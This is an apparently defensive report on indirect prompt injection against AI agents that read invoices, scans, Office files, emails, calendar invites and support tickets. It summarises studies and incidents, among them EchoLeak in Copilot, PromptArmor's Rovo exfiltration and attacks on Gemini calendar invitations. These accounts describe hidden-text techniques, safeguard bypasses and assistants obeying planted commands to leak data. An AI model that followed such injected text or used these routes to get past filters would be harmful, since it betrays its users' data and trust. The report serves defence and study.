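Running OCR on every image and filtering the transcript doesn't fully protect a model that still receives the image, as Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeat-After-Me*. They digitally added injected text to 100 document images and tried to make models call a tool that the user hadn't asked for. Without a defence, they succeeded on 47 percent of the images with GPT-5.5, 47 percent with Claude Opus 4.7 and 85 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then had another model transcribe each image, leaving out any injections it noticed, and supplied the transcript with the original image. The success rates fell only to 38, 19 and 46 percent,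 respectively.

Surprisingly, an unfiltered transcript worked better on all three models when a warning before and after it described the text as untrusted, with rates of 21, 6 and 5 percent. But Chen and colleagues developed the images against undefended models and didn't let the attacker adapt to any of the defences, so these figures probably overstate how well all of the defences work.

### Turning text into pictures as a defence

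Although images can carry injections past a filter, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, propose using them as a defence. Their method, Pictionary, converts untrusted text into an image before the model receives it. The system prompt and the user's request stay as text.

Developers train these models to follow instructions mostly with typed text, while images usually appear as things to describe or answer questions about. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected a model to read a command in a picture but be less likely to obey it than a typed one.

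The first tests used harmless requests. Six models nearly always followed a single instruction, whether it was typed or in an image. When given two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, they favoured the typed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed instruction about twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 followed it about 300 times as often.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the defence on ten models. In tests using a fixed set of attacks on models reading a user-supplied document, the defence cut the attack success rate from 75 percent to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 64 percent for Grok 4.3.

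A harder test used simulated banking tasks. The attacks came from two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the work. Some were aimed specifically at the image version. The researchers replayed every attack they had found against six models and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked. The share of compromised cases fell from 97.6 to 9.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3 to 31.0 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 97.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

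The two strongest models gained little because they were already fairly resistant. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 14.3 to 11.9 percent and GPT-5.5 from 19.0 to 16.7 percent. A company that can afford a stronger model might therefore get more protection from upgrading than from converting its text.

Pictionary reduced three models' success rates on multi-step customer service tasks by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Success at fixing software bugs fell more, by 9 or 10 percentage points for two of the three models, since one misread character can spoil a code edit. An agent could also misread the account number on an invoice, and might report the wrong number with no sign of doubt.

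Zhang and colleagues also warn that the protection could fade as training changes. After they trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Developers who train agents to operate a computer by looking at the screen may similarly be teaching them to follow instructions in images.

Pictionary offers nothing for scanned invoices, because they are already pictures.

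### The same documents as text and as images

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (November 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues examined which injected requests still work after text is converted to page images. They made a text version and a page-image version of each of 191 English sources, which came with a question and reference answers. Eighty sources had questions about research papers, 69 covered a range of subjects, and 42 had questions that required evidence from several passages.

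Both versions in each pair had the same question, facts and injected command. The system prompt told the model to treat the source as untrusted. Each injected command was to add a marker after the answer, put the answer and the marker into a set format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often six models complied when they received the source as text and as images.

| Model | Marker added, text → image | Answer reformatted, text → image | Answer replaced, text → image |
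|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0% | 72.12% → 0% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0% | 5.11% → 0% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0% |

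Putting the instructions in images made attacks that add a marker or change the format less successful on every model. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, still replaced its answer in 78 percent of cases, a weakness that testing only with added markers would have missed. Gemini almost never replaced its answer but often added the marker or changed the format.

Haiku rarely obeyed the typed commands, so its zero rates with images are weak evidence that images help. GPT-5-nano's rates on the first two attacks fell from above 70 percent to zero, so the change of format did reduce how often it obeyed them.

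Liu and colleagues scored answers to the original questions by how closely the wording matched the reference answers. Each model's score with images was between 93 and 102 percent of its score with text. They then wrote a new question for each source that required the model to combine two pieces of evidence. On these questions, Qwen's score with images was 62 percent of its text score, GPT-5-nano's was 89 percent and DeepSeek's was 97 percent. The other three models scored no lower with images than with text.

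Checking an invoice often requires combining information from different pages, such as applying a discount on page two to a price on page one. A company that tests only whether an agent can find the total could miss errors in this step.

### Reading a command without obeying it

An attack through an image may fail because the model could not read the command, or because it read the command and carried on with the user's task. A blurry page could cause the first kind of failure, but a clearer scan would remove that protection.

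To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues used a subset of 90 sources. They asked three models to copy out the injected passage and, in a separate test, to identify what it requested, then compared the answers with what the models did when asked the original question. Gemini copied and correctly identified more than 90 percent of the commands to add a marker or reformat the answer, but carried out only 38 percent of the marker commands and 58 percent of the reformatting commands. GPT-5-nano copied and identified more than half of these commands but carried out none.

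They also kept the page images the same and changed only what the user permitted. When the user allowed the model to follow requests in the document, Gemini carried out every command to add a marker or reformat the answer. Qwen carried them out much more often too, so these commands must have been readable even when the models didn't follow them.

A low score on the copying test doesn't prove that a model can't read the text. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen the replacement commands as text and asked it to transcribe them, it followed 89 of the 90 instead. The result also suggests a danger in using a general-purpose language model as an OCR tool, since the model may follow instructions on a page it is supposed to copy.

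Converting scans to text can make an agent more likely to follow commands embedded in them. Liu and colleagues also ran OCR on the page images and gave Qwen the transcripts without correcting the errors. Qwen carried out 42 percent of the commands to add a marker or reformat the answer, compared with 1 percent when it was given the images and 71 percent when it was given the original text.

Correcting the OCR errors in the commands made Qwen more likely to reproduce the requested marker exactly, but had no clear effect on how often it followed them. A poor scan might therefore garble an account number in a command without stopping the model from following the rest.

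Liu and colleagues also examined where Qwen represented the commands. With text, preventing the rest of the input from drawing on the command's position stopped the attack completely. With images, blocking the equivalent area hardly helped, and they had to block the whole page. The vision encoder had apparently spread the command across other parts of the page's representation, so removing a suspicious patch after encoding may leave a usable copy elsewhere.

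### More than one attempt

Most of these comparisons measured how often a fixed command worked, but an attacker can send several invoices, each with a different version of the command. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of each type of command, ranked them on 30 sources, and tried them in that order on 60 others. They counted a source as compromised if any version tried so far had worked.

On the first try, Qwen was 37 percentage points less likely to add the marker when it received images. After eight tries, the gap was 3 points. The attack that reformatted answers succeeded on every source in both forms. Gemini's gaps for these two attacks also largely closed, while GPT-5-nano stayed better protected with images.

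This experiment placed and worded the commands differently from the main comparison, and that change alone made Qwen more vulnerable to attacks in images. Part of the protection shown in the table therefore depended on how the researchers presented the attack. Rendering the images more coarsely gave Qwen more protection but also made its answers worse, and a low attack success rate means little if the model can no longer read the document properly.

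Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference on document images. Fixed instructions in plain language succeeded at most 18 percent of the time on the three commercial models, while attacks revised based on each model's behaviour succeeded at least 47 percent of the time. The researchers allowed up to 1,600 tries per image, far more than a supplier could send to the furniture maker's mailbox unnoticed. But an attacker with access to the same model could make most of those tries elsewhere, and some of the finished attacks also worked on other images and models.

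Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence about agents because their attackers adapted and the harm involved tool calls. Liu and colleagues show what an average can hide, but their injected requests only changed an answer, and most of their models were small or inexpensive. Together, the studies support converting text to images as an extra precaution for a model that resists image commands in the company's own tests, but not giving such an agent more power to make payments.

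For PDFs, page images have the separate advantage of keeping out text that a person can't see. For scans, Liu and colleagues' OCR result suggests that sending the picture directly may be safer than adding a bare transcript to the prompt. But that result comes from one small model, and Chen and colleagues got their lowest average rate by adding a clearly labelled transcript. A company would need to test its own model with both.

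None of this does much to stop data injection, because an agent has to take facts from an invoice whether the invoice arrives as text or as an image.

### The picture a person approves

A clerk who checks a scan before passing it to the agent may see a different image from the one the model receives, because many systems shrink large images first. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that text invisible at full size can appear in the smaller copy. Its post, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, describes successful tests on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark.

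In one demonstration, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool, and the agent sent the user's calendar data to an attacker. The setup approved every action automatically, and the tool didn't show the smaller version of the picture that the model received. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the original image instead of the one the model received. Google may have changed these products since.

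Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If the software must alter an image, it should show the user the altered version. An invoice agent's approval screen should therefore show the exact image the model received. The company also advises that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation, which would help even if the clerk overlooked the text.

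Attackers can also mislead a model without adding any words. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) found that barely visible changes to a document image could alter a model's answers, though the attackers needed full access to the model.

### Few tests use real paper

Liu and colleagues made clean page images from digital text. Chen and colleagues used images from a standard collection of documents but added the injections digitally. Neither study printed an invoice containing an injection, scanned it and measured what an agent did. Published tests of that kind on receipts or handwritten forms are also scarce. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which concerns cameras in wearable devices, notes that most research on injection through images uses digital pictures. It cites earlier experiments in which printed text still misled models after being photographed, so printing an injection doesn't necessarily stop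 it from working. It is still unclear how much creases, shadows and poor focus reduce the risk for a document agent.

In the largest recent test on real images, *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether brain scans from 600 MRI studies showed a tumour. None of the models was approved for diagnosis, and their median accuracy was only 69 percent. When the researchers added visible text from a radiology report to the images, every model reported a tumour in every healthy brain.

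A radiology report contains findings, not instructions, so this is closer to data injection than to a planted command. Text that human reviewers couldn't see also worked, with a median success rate of 57 percent. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt lowered this to 44 percent. Akbasli and colleagues conclude that defensive prompts aren't enough and call for provenance controls and human checks.

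Text in an image can mislead a model without being malicious. Researchers from Mainz and the EKFZ for Digital Health in Dresden reported in 2025 that writing on medical images could distort models' judgments, and called these cases "incidental" prompt injections. An old "PAID" stamp on a reused form might mislead an invoice agent in the same way.

Models already read handwriting at scale. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026), a model graded 1,752 handwritten mathematics papers from a Belgian university entrance exam. It read the answers directly as images, which let it assess drawings and disregard crossed-out work. Its scores correlated closely with those of human graders (0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

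Students have an obvious motive to write a note to the grader, but the study doesn't mention this in its five research questions or its stated limitations. Its accuracy figures therefore don't measure how the system would respond to such a note.

The system's design would still limit the damage. In each call, the model sees one student's answer to one question and decides whether it meets each criterion. Ordinary software then adds up the marks. A successful note could get the student full marks on that question and change the written feedback, but it couldn't raise the score above the maximum or affect anyone else's grade.

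## File properties, comments, file names and invisible characters

Besides the text on the page, Harrow's invoice PDF has a title, an author, a creation date and a file name that someone at Harrow chose. If Harrow also sends a spreadsheet of line items, it may contain comments, hidden rows and image descriptions. The furniture maker's staff rarely look at any of this, but some of it can reach the model.

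Most of these fields have honest uses, so removing them has a cost:

| Field | Who can write it | What removing it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Title, author and creation date | The sender's software, and anyone who edits the file | Ways to search and sort an archive |
| Image data, such as time, place and caption | A camera or editing program, and anyone who edits the file | Evidence of when and where a driver photographed a delivery |
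| Comments and tracked changes | Anyone who edits the document | Objections, questions and the history of a negotiation |
| Hidden sheets, rows and columns | Anyone who edits the spreadsheet | Lookup tables and workings |
| Alternative text | The author, or software that describes images | Descriptions for people who can't see the images |
| File name | The sender, unless the receiving system renames the file | Invoice numbers and other references |
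| HTML comments | Whoever writes the page or its template | Notes for developers |
| Invisible characters | Anyone who types or pastes text | Correct display of some Indic scripts and emoji |

### Fields the sender writes and fields the system writes

The word "metadata" covers both information the sender controls and information the sender doesn't. Harrow can set a PDF's author property to anything, but can't control the arrival time that the furniture maker's own mail server records.

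Suppose the invoice arrives on 1 June and payment is due thirty days later, on 1 July. The mail server records the arrival date, but the PDF's creation date is 2 May. An agent that takes the creation date as the arrival date will conclude that payment is due on 1 June and queue the £4,200 payment a month early. Harrow may have changed the creation date on purpose, or it may have prepared the invoice in May and sent it late.

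Software that loads documents can make this mistake easier by returning both sorts of field together. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) describes a system for searching the Rubin Observatory's documents. Its loaders attach a source file, a creation date and a page number to the extracted text. The loader works out the page number itself, but a PDF's creation date normally comes from the file, so the file's author can change it. The document converter in *Docling* (2025) can also supply a passage's position on the page, which the receiving software creates too. A model that gets all these fields in one list can't tell which ones an outsider filled in unless something marks the difference.

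The sender can also control the value of a field that the system records. The furniture maker's software records each attachment's file name, but Harrow chose the name. If Harrow puts "approved" in the file name because its own sales manager approved the invoice, the agent could mistake this for the furniture maker's approval.

### Document properties and file names

Some of the best evidence on document properties comes from people who hide instructions protectively, such as conference organisers trying to catch reviewers who upload papers to a chatbot and submit whatever it writes. According to *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026), the machine-learning conference ICML put hidden instructions in papers this year and rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers who had broken its rules.

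Ma and colleagues compared several places to hide instructions in a PDF, using 120 papers and five commercial chatbots, two of which they tested with two models each. Some instructions told the chatbot to refuse to write a review, and others told it to include certain phrases. Instructions in the PDF's properties never worked. Text placed outside the visible page got the phrases into 73 percent of the reviews that ChatGPT wrote with GPT-5.1, but into none of those from Qwen or Doubao. The most effective method was to hide the instructions among the text of the page, which got the phrases into 84 percent of reviews on average.

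It is reassuring that instructions in document properties failed against those chatbots, but the experiment doesn't show whether the software discarded the properties or the models ignored them. A company's own retrieval system may treat them differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes loaders that keep the source address, section title and timestamp with each document so that the system can filter its results and cite them.

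File names may be more likely to reach the model. Ma and colleagues list them among the metadata that chatbots' document software typically keeps, but they didn't test instructions placed there.

### Hidden cells, comments and alternative text in Office files

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular document loaders on Word, HTML and PDF files. Its 19 techniques for hiding or disguising text succeeded in 74.4 percent of 357 scenarios. That figure pools very different techniques, so it is little help in deciding which fields to worry about.

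*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual fields in Office files. It shares two authors with Liu and Ming's work on PDFs and takes a similar approach. Of the eight tools tested on spreadsheets, six passed on text from hidden sheets and all eight passed on text from hidden columns. Results varied more among the nine tools tested on Word files. Only pandoc and Microsoft's markitdown passed on the alternative text of images, and only pandoc passed on descriptions attached to tables.

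A field that few tools read can still matter if a popular product uses one of those tools. Anthropic's published instructions for handling documents in its Claude app use pandoc for Word files. Four of the 11 AI services in the study, including Claude, repeated false information that the researchers had placed in table descriptions.

Liu and colleagues found 21 ways for an Office file to pass a model content that the file's normal editing view doesn't show. They built 210 documents from extracts of financial reports, each with one false fact planted in one of these ways. Four services that accept Office files through an API repeated the false fact in 48 to 76 percent of trials, depending on the service. None did so in 840 trials with clean versions of the same documents.

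As with PDFs, the ingestion path mattered more than the model. Three Claude models of different ability were all exposed to the same 16 of the 21 mechanisms. A routine software update can also change what the model receives. For example, pandoc 3.8.3 ignored text boxes positioned off the page, but version 3.10 read them.

Comments get less attention in these experiments, but *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports how common they are. In a sample of 2,229 files, mostly from public bodies, 5 percent of spreadsheets had cell comments and 6 percent had hidden sheets. Speaker notes, which many extractors read, were in 71 percent of presentations. A filter that rejected every file with such a feature would block many legitimate files. The rates also vary by source, since fewer than 2 percent of the spreadsheets in Liu and colleagues' sample had hidden sheets.

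Extractors also leave out content that a person can see. Li found Word extractors that dropped footers, footnotes and tracked insertions. If a tracked change in a contract Harrow is negotiating with the furniture maker extends the payment terms from thirty days to sixty, the agent may never receive the new figure. The clerk and the agent would then be working from different terms, even without an attack.

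Spreadsheets can mislead an agent without hiding any text. Companies often display large figures in thousands, so a cell that stores 1,000,000 may appear on screen as $1,000. Li tested eight AI products on a file like this in October 2026, and seven gave the stored amount in at least nine of ten tries without noting the difference. In a separate test, Li gave the extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and all three accepted the wrong total every time. Opus checked the total against the line items, but the extractor had left those unscaled too, so the sum matched.

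Neither study tested the metadata that cameras write into photographs. A vision-language model can work from the picture alone, so this metadata would matter mainly where other software adds it to the prompt.

### HTML comments

Browsers don't display HTML comments, which web developers use to leave notes in a page's code. *When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a comment could influence an agent when placed in a "skill", a document that tells the agent how to do a task. A person reading the formatted skill doesn't see the comment, but the model receives the raw text.

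The researchers asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. With the clean skill, neither model mentioned any of three sensitive tools, which could list a computer's settings, read files or contact outside servers. After the researchers added a comment with malicious instructions to the skill, both models named at least one of the tools. In a third test, the researchers also added a warning to treat skills as untrusted and limited what the surrounding software would run. Both models then ignored the malicious instructions and pointed them out. The warning probably helped more than the limits did, because the researchers scored what the models wrote.

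These results are weak evidence about invoices. Wang and colleagues report only a yes or no for each of six combinations of model and condition, and they counted an attack as successful if the model named a tool, even though nothing ran. The agent is also supposed to follow a skill, so a skill starts with authority that a comment in a supplier's file lacks.

People use HTML comments this way outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injected instructions from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources. About 70 percent were in parts that a browser doesn't display, such as comments, metadata and the headers sent with a page. The 13 models tested complied at most 8 percent of the time with plain text, and between 0.2 and 1.1 percent of the time when the input kept clues about the page's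 structure.

### Characters that display as nothing

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes invisible characters that control how text behaves. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) checked 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It found that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, though other programs might show some of them.

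Models receive invisible characters even though a screen doesn't show them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models can read and follow instructions written in one set of invisible characters. The paper proposes a protective use for such text: a teacher hides it in an assignment brief to detect answers copied from a chatbot.

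Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often five models follow invisible instructions. The models answered trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without hints or tools, they followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1 percent of the time. When they could run code but had no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11 percent. When they could run code and the system prompt explained how to decode the hidden text, the rate reached 98 to 100 percent in some cases.

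A supplier can't normally write to the system prompt, so the lower figures are closer to the furniture maker's situation. The results are also a reason for the company not to let its invoice agent run code unless the agent needs to. The models tested included Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, which are now well behind the best available. Graves tested harmless trivia answers rather than tool calls such as payments.

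The security company Trend Micro advises companies to filter out any document with invisible characters before adding it to an AI system's knowledge base. Taken literally, this would exclude many legitimate documents, because some Indic scripts and emoji need invisible characters to display correctly. Graves instead recommends removing one block of characters and looking for suspicious sequences of others.

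### Stripping, normalising and labelling

The simplest response is to strip fields that the agent doesn't need. An invoice agent can do its job without the PDF's title and author, and the company can keep the original file in case a person wants them. Stripping causes more problems in a retrieval system that uses titles and dates to find and cite documents. It would also remove the protective instructions that conference organisers add.

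Stripping works only where the company knows what to look for. Ma and colleagues used the chatbot Doubao to test several cleaning rules on 12 papers in which they had hidden instructions. A rule based on text position completely defeated one hiding method, a rule based on font size defeated another, and a rule based on how the file draws text defeated a third. Each rule left the other two methods largely intact. Tools that compare extracted text with the visible page can miss instructions in the file's properties. Murray's PhantomLint, for example, checks blocks of text on the page but not the properties.

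Normalising means rebuilding the document as a person would see it and giving the model only that version. Li's tool, Prism, does this for Office files by leaving out hidden text, applying number formats and restoring visible footers. It corrected all five of Li's attacks and 28 further test documents, and three models then answered every question correctly. But Li designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent test would be more convincing.

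Prism takes about half a millisecond when the file's own rules determine what a person would see. When the layout matters, it has to render the document, which takes about 12 seconds. Nearly all presentations and about a fifth of Word documents would need rendering. When used to check another extractor, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, though several of the flagged files did contain text that a reader wouldn't see. The 193 files came from a collection for testing software, so the rate for business mail could differ.

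Normalising also removes comments and hidden workings that an agent may need, for example when a manager asks it to answer the comments on a contract. Labelling keeps such text and shows the model where it came from. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a way to help the model discount content the reader never saw. Khodayari and colleagues' results with structured web pages and Chen and colleagues' results with labelled transcripts offer some support for this. But Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag, so a label may reduce the risk without removing it.

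When a fact controls a payment, the company can use ordinary software instead of relying on the model to detect a label. The software can calculate the due date from the mail server's arrival time and ignore the date in Harrow's file.

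## Emails, calendar invitations and support tickets

Harrow's invoice reached the furniture maker by email, and an email can carry an injection even when the attached PDF is clean. Anyone who knows or guesses an email address can write to it. Calendars are often just as open, because some add invitations before the recipient accepts them. Support forms are also meant for strangers to fill in.

Agents often read these messages without anyone asking them to. An invoice agent watches its mailbox all day. A general office assistant may search the mailbox whenever its user asks a question, so an email the user never opened can end up in its context.

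The same agent can usually also see private data and send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". If the furniture maker's purchasing manager asks an assistant to compare timber quotes, the assistant retrieves Harrow's email along with the prices of Harrow's competitors. An injection in the email could instruct the assistant to send those prices to Harrow. An agent that forwards invoices can be used for fraud even if it sees no private data.

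There is plenty of evidence from researchers that attacks through emails, calendar invitations and support tickets can work, a growing amount that criminals have tried them, and very little that they have caused known losses. Reports make all three claims, which are easy to confuse.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that they could steal a company's data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office software. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker needed no account at the company and no malware.

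*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study, describes the route. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. Some time afterwards, the employee asks Copilot a question about internal business, and Copilot retrieves the email along with company material. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and writes an answer that makes the employee's software send the attacker's server a request containing confidential details from the context. The answer doesn't mention the email, so the employee has no reason to suspect it.

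Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and the attacker used that access. Ravia (2025) calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" in Aim's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, and warns that other retrieval-based assistants may have the same weakness.

Microsoft had three protections in place. A classifier checked incoming content for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites limited where the Copilot window could load content from. Aim bypassed all three. Detecting the attack was the hardest part, because it was written as normal business prose. The other two protections only had to control where an answer could send data, and gaps in such controls are usually easier to close once they are known.

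The press called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The employee doesn't have to click a link or open the email, but does have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, while in Reddy and Gujral's account the theft happens only when the employee asks a question and Copilot retrieves the email. The difference is small for someone who uses Copilot every day.

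Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May and then fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to work out which teams should handle a new kind of flaw. EchoLeak received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it.

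EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type in their subtitle and also write that it was "weaponized", but it was real-world only in the sense that researchers attacked a real product. Reddy and Gujral conclude that the early report and repair prevented harm. EchoLeak is still stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the attack worked on a finished product with its defences switched on.

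Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside content from internal content could have stopped the attack, because the assistant would never have mixed a stranger's email with the user's own documents and question. They write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

However, separation also blocks some legitimate tasks. If the furniture maker's clerk asks whether Harrow's latest invoice matches the agreed prices, the assistant needs both Harrow's email and the internal contract to answer. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a milder version, which marks outside text with a tag and tells the model not to obey it. This lets the assistant use both documents, but models don't reliably disregard instructions in tagged text.

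### Invitations and tickets that strangers can create

The sender of a calendar invitation writes its title and description. In a 2025 project, Nassi, Cohen and Yair used invitations to trick Google's assistant Gemini into deleting events, leaking the user's emails through the browser, and streaming video of the user over Zoom. In a home with connected devices, it also opened windows and turned on the boiler. The news site DIGIT reported that the project covered fourteen scenarios. Google's security team told reporters it hadn't seen such attacks outside research.

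In January 2026, researchers at the security company Miggo demonstrated another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the injected text had no effect until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then loaded all the relevant events, including the attacker's, and leaked private calendar data through an event's description. The flaw had been fixed by the time TechRadar published *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*.

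People outside a company can often see the events they share with its staff, so an agent that can write calendar events may also be able to send messages to outsiders. A company looking for ways data can leave might check email and web access but overlook the calendar.

Outsiders can also inject instructions through support tickets. The security company Cato demonstrated an attack on a server that connects AI assistants to Atlassian's products, which include Jira for tracking tickets and Confluence for storing a company's internal documents. In Willison's summary, an outsider submits a ticket containing an injection, an employee asks an assistant to handle the ticket, and the assistant follows the injection with the employee's privileges. The assistant can then alter internal records or copy private data into the outsider's ticket.

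A support desk has to reply to the people who open tickets, so the company can't prevent data leaks by blocking replies. It can limit what the agent can look up while handling an outsider's ticket. An agent that answers questions about late deliveries needs access to the customer's own orders, but not to other customers' orders or the engineering team's documents.

### Rovo and the uploaded document

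Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira and Confluence. On 5 August 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. In its demonstration, a user finds a document online that looks like a guide to managing a work backlog, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help organising some Jira tickets. The document contains a hidden injection. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, but also sends what it finds to the attacker's website.

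Rovo never asked the user to approve the transfer. If the user returned to the chat later, they saw the suggested ticket changes but no sign of the theft.

In this example, the attacker used an injection in a file to steal support tickets. PromptArmor writes that a support ticket from outside, a web page or a connected application could also carry the injection, but its published demonstration doesn't use any of these.

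The data left through Rovo's tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor found that Rovo would open an address it had composed itself, so an injection could make it put private data into the request. Turning off web search for the whole organization didn't prevent this, because that setting left the tool enabled.

The Hacker News (2026) narrowed some of the claims about this case. PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but the user has to upload the poisoned file and make a request. Only the data transfer at the end needs no click. The attacker can get only the data that this user could open, though that may still be a lot if the assistant is connected to many applications. Only PromptArmor has reported that the attack works with web search off.

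The attack on Rovo thus depends more on luck than EchoLeak, in which an outsider can email a chosen employee. Rovo's attacker has to hope that somebody picks up a document and gives it to the assistant. Tickets submitted from outside would remove that obstacle if they work as PromptArmor expects.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor two days later and assigned a case number but, according to PromptArmor, did not respond to follow-ups in June and July. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. As of 8 August, The Hacker News had found no confirmation of a fix.

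Atlassian did fix a different flaw in Rovo on 8 July. Another security firm, Varonis, had shown that a specially prepared link could load an attacker's instructions into the chat when a user clicked it. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor made clear whether that fix affected attacks through documents. A company that reads that Atlassian has fixed "the Rovo flaw" could easily confuse the two flaws.

Neither firm reported that anyone had used its technique against a real organization, so the Rovo attacks also count as demonstrations. Rovo is on by default for Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise customers. They can block it for particular applications, and some Enterprise customers can restrict it to certain groups of users. But The Hacker News notes that on a site with several applications from the Jira family, Rovo's chat stays available until the company has blocked it in all of them.

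### What criminals have tried

Most injections that criminals have sent by email targeted security software. Many companies now use AI models to decide whether incoming messages are dangerous, and text in an email can mislead the model checking it. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early case from 6 September 2025. The security firm StrongestLayer found a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden text instructing AI scanners to classify it as harmless.

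Scholten and Filar (June 2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attacks of this kind made up almost all the prompt injections they were seeing in real email. Both work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection. On its product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, the company uses "indirect" for attacks that try to change a security tool's verdict and "direct" for attacks that try to make an agent act. Most researchers would call both indirect, since the text comes from a stranger.

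Criminals have reason to attack the scanner first, because their messages must get past it to reach anyone. An input filter built on a language model also reads text written by strangers, so it is exposed to injected instructions.

One researcher told IT Brew about phishing emails padded with tiny, irrelevant text, apparently to make AI filters mistake them for innocent messages. He had counted a few dozen distinct examples in one week, but said, "We did not see it work". Invisible characters in an email don't prove that someone is trying to command an agent, because in September Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that used them for another purpose.

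By July 2026, criminals could buy software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers offered it on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Some of the examples contained instructions for an agent to send out financial files. The calendar invitation was designed to work on an agent that summarises the calendar, even if the user never accepts the meeting.

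An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but the product may still not work. Proofpoint doubted that agents would even process the injected text in one of the sample PDFs. Proofpoint sells email security and so has a commercial interest in the threat, but its report is fairly restrained. The company acknowledges that most reporting on prompt injection to date has come from research and speculation rather than from attacks by criminals.

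Proofpoint guesses that deceiving people is still profitable enough that criminals haven't switched to attacking agents. The scale of ordinary invoice fraud makes this plausible. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executive of each target company and asked its accounts-payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. Each email included an invented invoice and a forged conversation with a supplier. If, for illustration, one email in 100,000 had led to a payment, the campaign would have brought in about $500,000 without fooling a model.

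### One email for the person and the assistant

Criminals can try to deceive people and agents with the same email. Barracuda, another seller of email security, described such a campaign on 7 October 2026, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026). The company had already reported malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025).

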